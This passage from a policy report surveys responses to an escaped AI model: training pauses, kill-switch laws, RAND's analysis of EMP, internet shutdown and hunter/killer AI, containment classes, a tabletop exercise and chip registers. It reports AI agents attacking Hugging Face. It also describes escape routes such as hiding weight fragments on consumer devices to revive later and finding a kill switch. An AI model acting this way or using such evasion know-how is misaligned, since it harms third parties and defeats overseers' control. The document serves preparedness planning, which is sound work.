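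Companies have been willing to stop models they still control. OpenAI reports that it suspended some training for two weeks after the July incident and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some training, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*.

Governments can order such a stop in some places. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). In the United States, members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in July that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The bill does not appear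 to have passed. After an escape, such powers could stop the developer's remaining copies and perhaps prevent a second escape, but they could not recall the escaped copy.

### Three options with global reach

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) of the American research organisation RAND examined what the United States might do alone and at short notice if a model had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. He considered an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and special-purpose AI, and found serious problems with all three.

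A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At its strongest, the pulse could put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long. But buildings weaken it considerably. Metal siding without windows reduces the field about tenfold, and Vermeer expects large computing facilities to be especially well shielded.

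Each explosion would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. To cover a tenth of the world's land, the United States would need:

15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² per explosion = 150 explosions

The nuclear explosions would have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover between them. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the first ones for the start of a war and respond with their own weapons. The electromagnetic pulse might damage electricity grids more than the computers inside data centres. That could deprive the model of power, but it would also deprive people of the electricity and communications they needed to deal with any surviving copies. Responders would have to strike a very large area unless they knew which data centres the model was using, and in that case they could simply cut off the power there.

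An internet shutdown would aim to stop the model from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt one:

| Target | Intended effect | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | The largest network companies withdraw the routes they announce, and most of the internet becomes unreachable | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable model might set up other routes |
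| The domain name system, which turns website names into numeric addresses | Its 13 root servers go offline, and most lookups fail after about a day | Three of the 12 operators are abroad, and a model can use numeric addresses directly |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables disrupts most traffic | Satellites, private links and hundreds of smaller exchanges remain |

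Vermeer thinks the domain name system may be the easiest target, because nine of its root operators are based in the United States and the others are in allied countries. It may also be the least useful, since people depend on website names much more than a model does.

A partial internet shutdown could still help against some designs. For example, many machines infected by a worm like the one Guan and colleagues built would fall idle because they could no longer reach a copy of the model. But copies with their own chips would keep running and could resume contact later. Banks, hospitals, traffic systems and the armed forces would also lose services they rely on, and the people hunting the model would have to coordinate without the internet.

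The third option is to use other AI systems against the escaped one. "Digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto the same machines and use up their computing power on pointless calculations. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the model and delete them. Both would have to break into computers at least as well as the model had. A kill switch would let people remove the vermin afterwards, but the model might find the switch and use it first.

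An AI built to hunt the escaped model may lose to it if its makers restrict it tightly enough to keep it under control, because the escaped model has no such restrictions. If they restrict it less, it may escape too. Governments could give the hunter entire data centres, which would be an important advantage over an escaped model that had only the chips it could get access to. Vermeer considers special-purpose AI more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built and tested such a system for this purpose.

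He concludes that prevention matters most and that governments should plan together before a crisis. His results are bleak partly because he looked only at measures that one country could take quickly and worldwide. He left out local steps, such as cutting power to data centres, that many countries could take at the same time if they had agreed on a plan. His study therefore doesn't show that a coordinated response would fail.

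### Containing the model and then removing it

Gruetzemacher tries to match the response to the incident. An accidental loss of control may end once someone breaks the connections between the systems involved, whereas in an adversarial one the system adapts to whatever responders do. He divides the responses to both into three classes:

| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
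|---|---|---|
| 0: no major limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments and points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, emergency controls on compute | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying the system compute, international action |
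| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns in many countries at once, separating infrastructure across borders | Shutting down power and factories despite catastrophic damage |

For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers that work automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. A breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected. Against an adversary, officials would escalate in steps, with more senior people authorising each successive step, and would keep every restriction in place until they had checked that the threat was gone. Circuit breakers would be relatively cheap to introduce now, but plans for the harsher steps would need approval from national security officials.

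Class 0 covers anything that responders can handle within a single data centre. Gruetzemacher expects the jump to Class 1 to be abrupt, because a system that has reached two or three data centres has probably reached many more. He describes a short "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable model has escaped but has not yet set up copies elsewhere. Local measures are most likely to work during this window, so fast detection matters a great deal. Class 1 measures assume that the model depends on infrastructure that the authorities can control, which may not be true if it has spread to consumer devices. Class 2 measures would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he would reserve them for a model about to take power away from humanity altogether.

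If responders restore the networks while contained copies remain, the model can spread again, so Gruetzemacher adds a second stage, threat neutralisation, before services return. He imagines a model that has hidden pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that the restrictions are ending, the program reassembles the model and restarts it. This would take a lot of preparation, and the revived model would run slowly. It seems more likely that somebody would restart a server or restore a backup without knowing that the model is on it.

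To guard against this, computers could restart in a "safe mode" for checks before returning to normal service. Gruetzemacher would also use Vermeer's hunter/killer AI at this stage, when there is more time and the model can do less. The surest method is to leave the networks off or replace the hardware altogether, but he doubts that any government would do either unless the damage were already enormous.

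He also recommends preparing food reserves, more reliable medicine supplies and backup power in advance, so that a shutdown does less harm. Officials are more likely to order one in time if they know people can survive it.

### A rehearsal in Washington's style

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a two-hour exercise that RAND began in spring 2025 to test how officials might handle such a crisis. In each run, 11 to 14 people played members of a National Security Council committee advising the president. Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

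In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second round, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

Participants had the most trouble working out who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a conflict in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had escaped, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

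They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems without shutting down everything, but had no list of what to unplug and no established way to work with the companies that ran the equipment. They had no quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model, no communications that the agents could not have compromised, and no existing back channel to Beijing. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second round.

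The exercise is good evidence of what officials would ask for, but weaker evidence of what would work, since RAND's researchers decided how far the agents had spread. The attribution problem is realistic, though. Hugging Face cut off the agents that were attacking it on 13 July 2026, and OpenAI first found evidence that they might be its own on 20 July. That delay was as long as the gap between the exercise's two rounds, even though OpenAI was willing to help. The two companies made the connection partly because the same outside account appeared in both investigations. An escaped model that avoided leaving such traces could be much harder to identify.

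In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that there was no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on its warning signs, that developers rehearse their procedures for raising the alarm, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents. They also want governments to share more information with companies and others, including by tracking computing resources. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

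### What chip records could add

Chip policy could supply some of the information that RAND's participants were missing, but most of the necessary records and equipment do not exist yet:

| What responders need | What exists in December 2026 | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The location of large clusters | Export records, inventories from some authorised data centres abroad, outside estimates | A register of chips that owners update after each sale or move |
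| The names of people renting AI servers | Each cloud company's own accounts and bills, and checks for Chinese ownership | Compulsory identity checks on a much wider range of customers |
| A way to stop particular chips | Asking the owner, or cutting the power | Remote disabling, or licences that expire |

A register would show responders which data centres to isolate first. It would be most useful for large clusters, where many copies could run at once. A government could reach the biggest American owners without a register, so it would help more in reaching the many smaller owners abroad, if they had kept their entries up to date. But the Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, so records built on it would leave out chips sold and installed in the United States, where a model that escaped from an American company might well run first.

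Cloud providers' customer records could be more useful after a model escapes than before. A model opening an account would look like any other customer, but once investigators know roughly when it escaped and how it pays, they can ask every provider to search for matching accounts. Even an account under a false name would be linked to a payment method and a particular server, which the provider could switch off. Providers already hold much of this information for billing. However, no rule requires them all to collect the same details, and a model on a hijacked server would not appear in the records.

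Disabling chips remotely would be the most direct help, but responders could not count on it today. Nvidia says its chips have no kill switches. CNAS proposed operating licences for chips in 2024, but Axios reports that existing versions of the technology would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass it. Countries with access to the most advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them.

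Shutting down the internet would interfere with other emergency measures, because location checks and orders to disable a chip both need a network connection. Chips with expiring licences would also stop working once those ran out, including the chips running a hunter/killer AI. To keep some chips running, responders would have to identify them and send them longer licences before cutting the connection.
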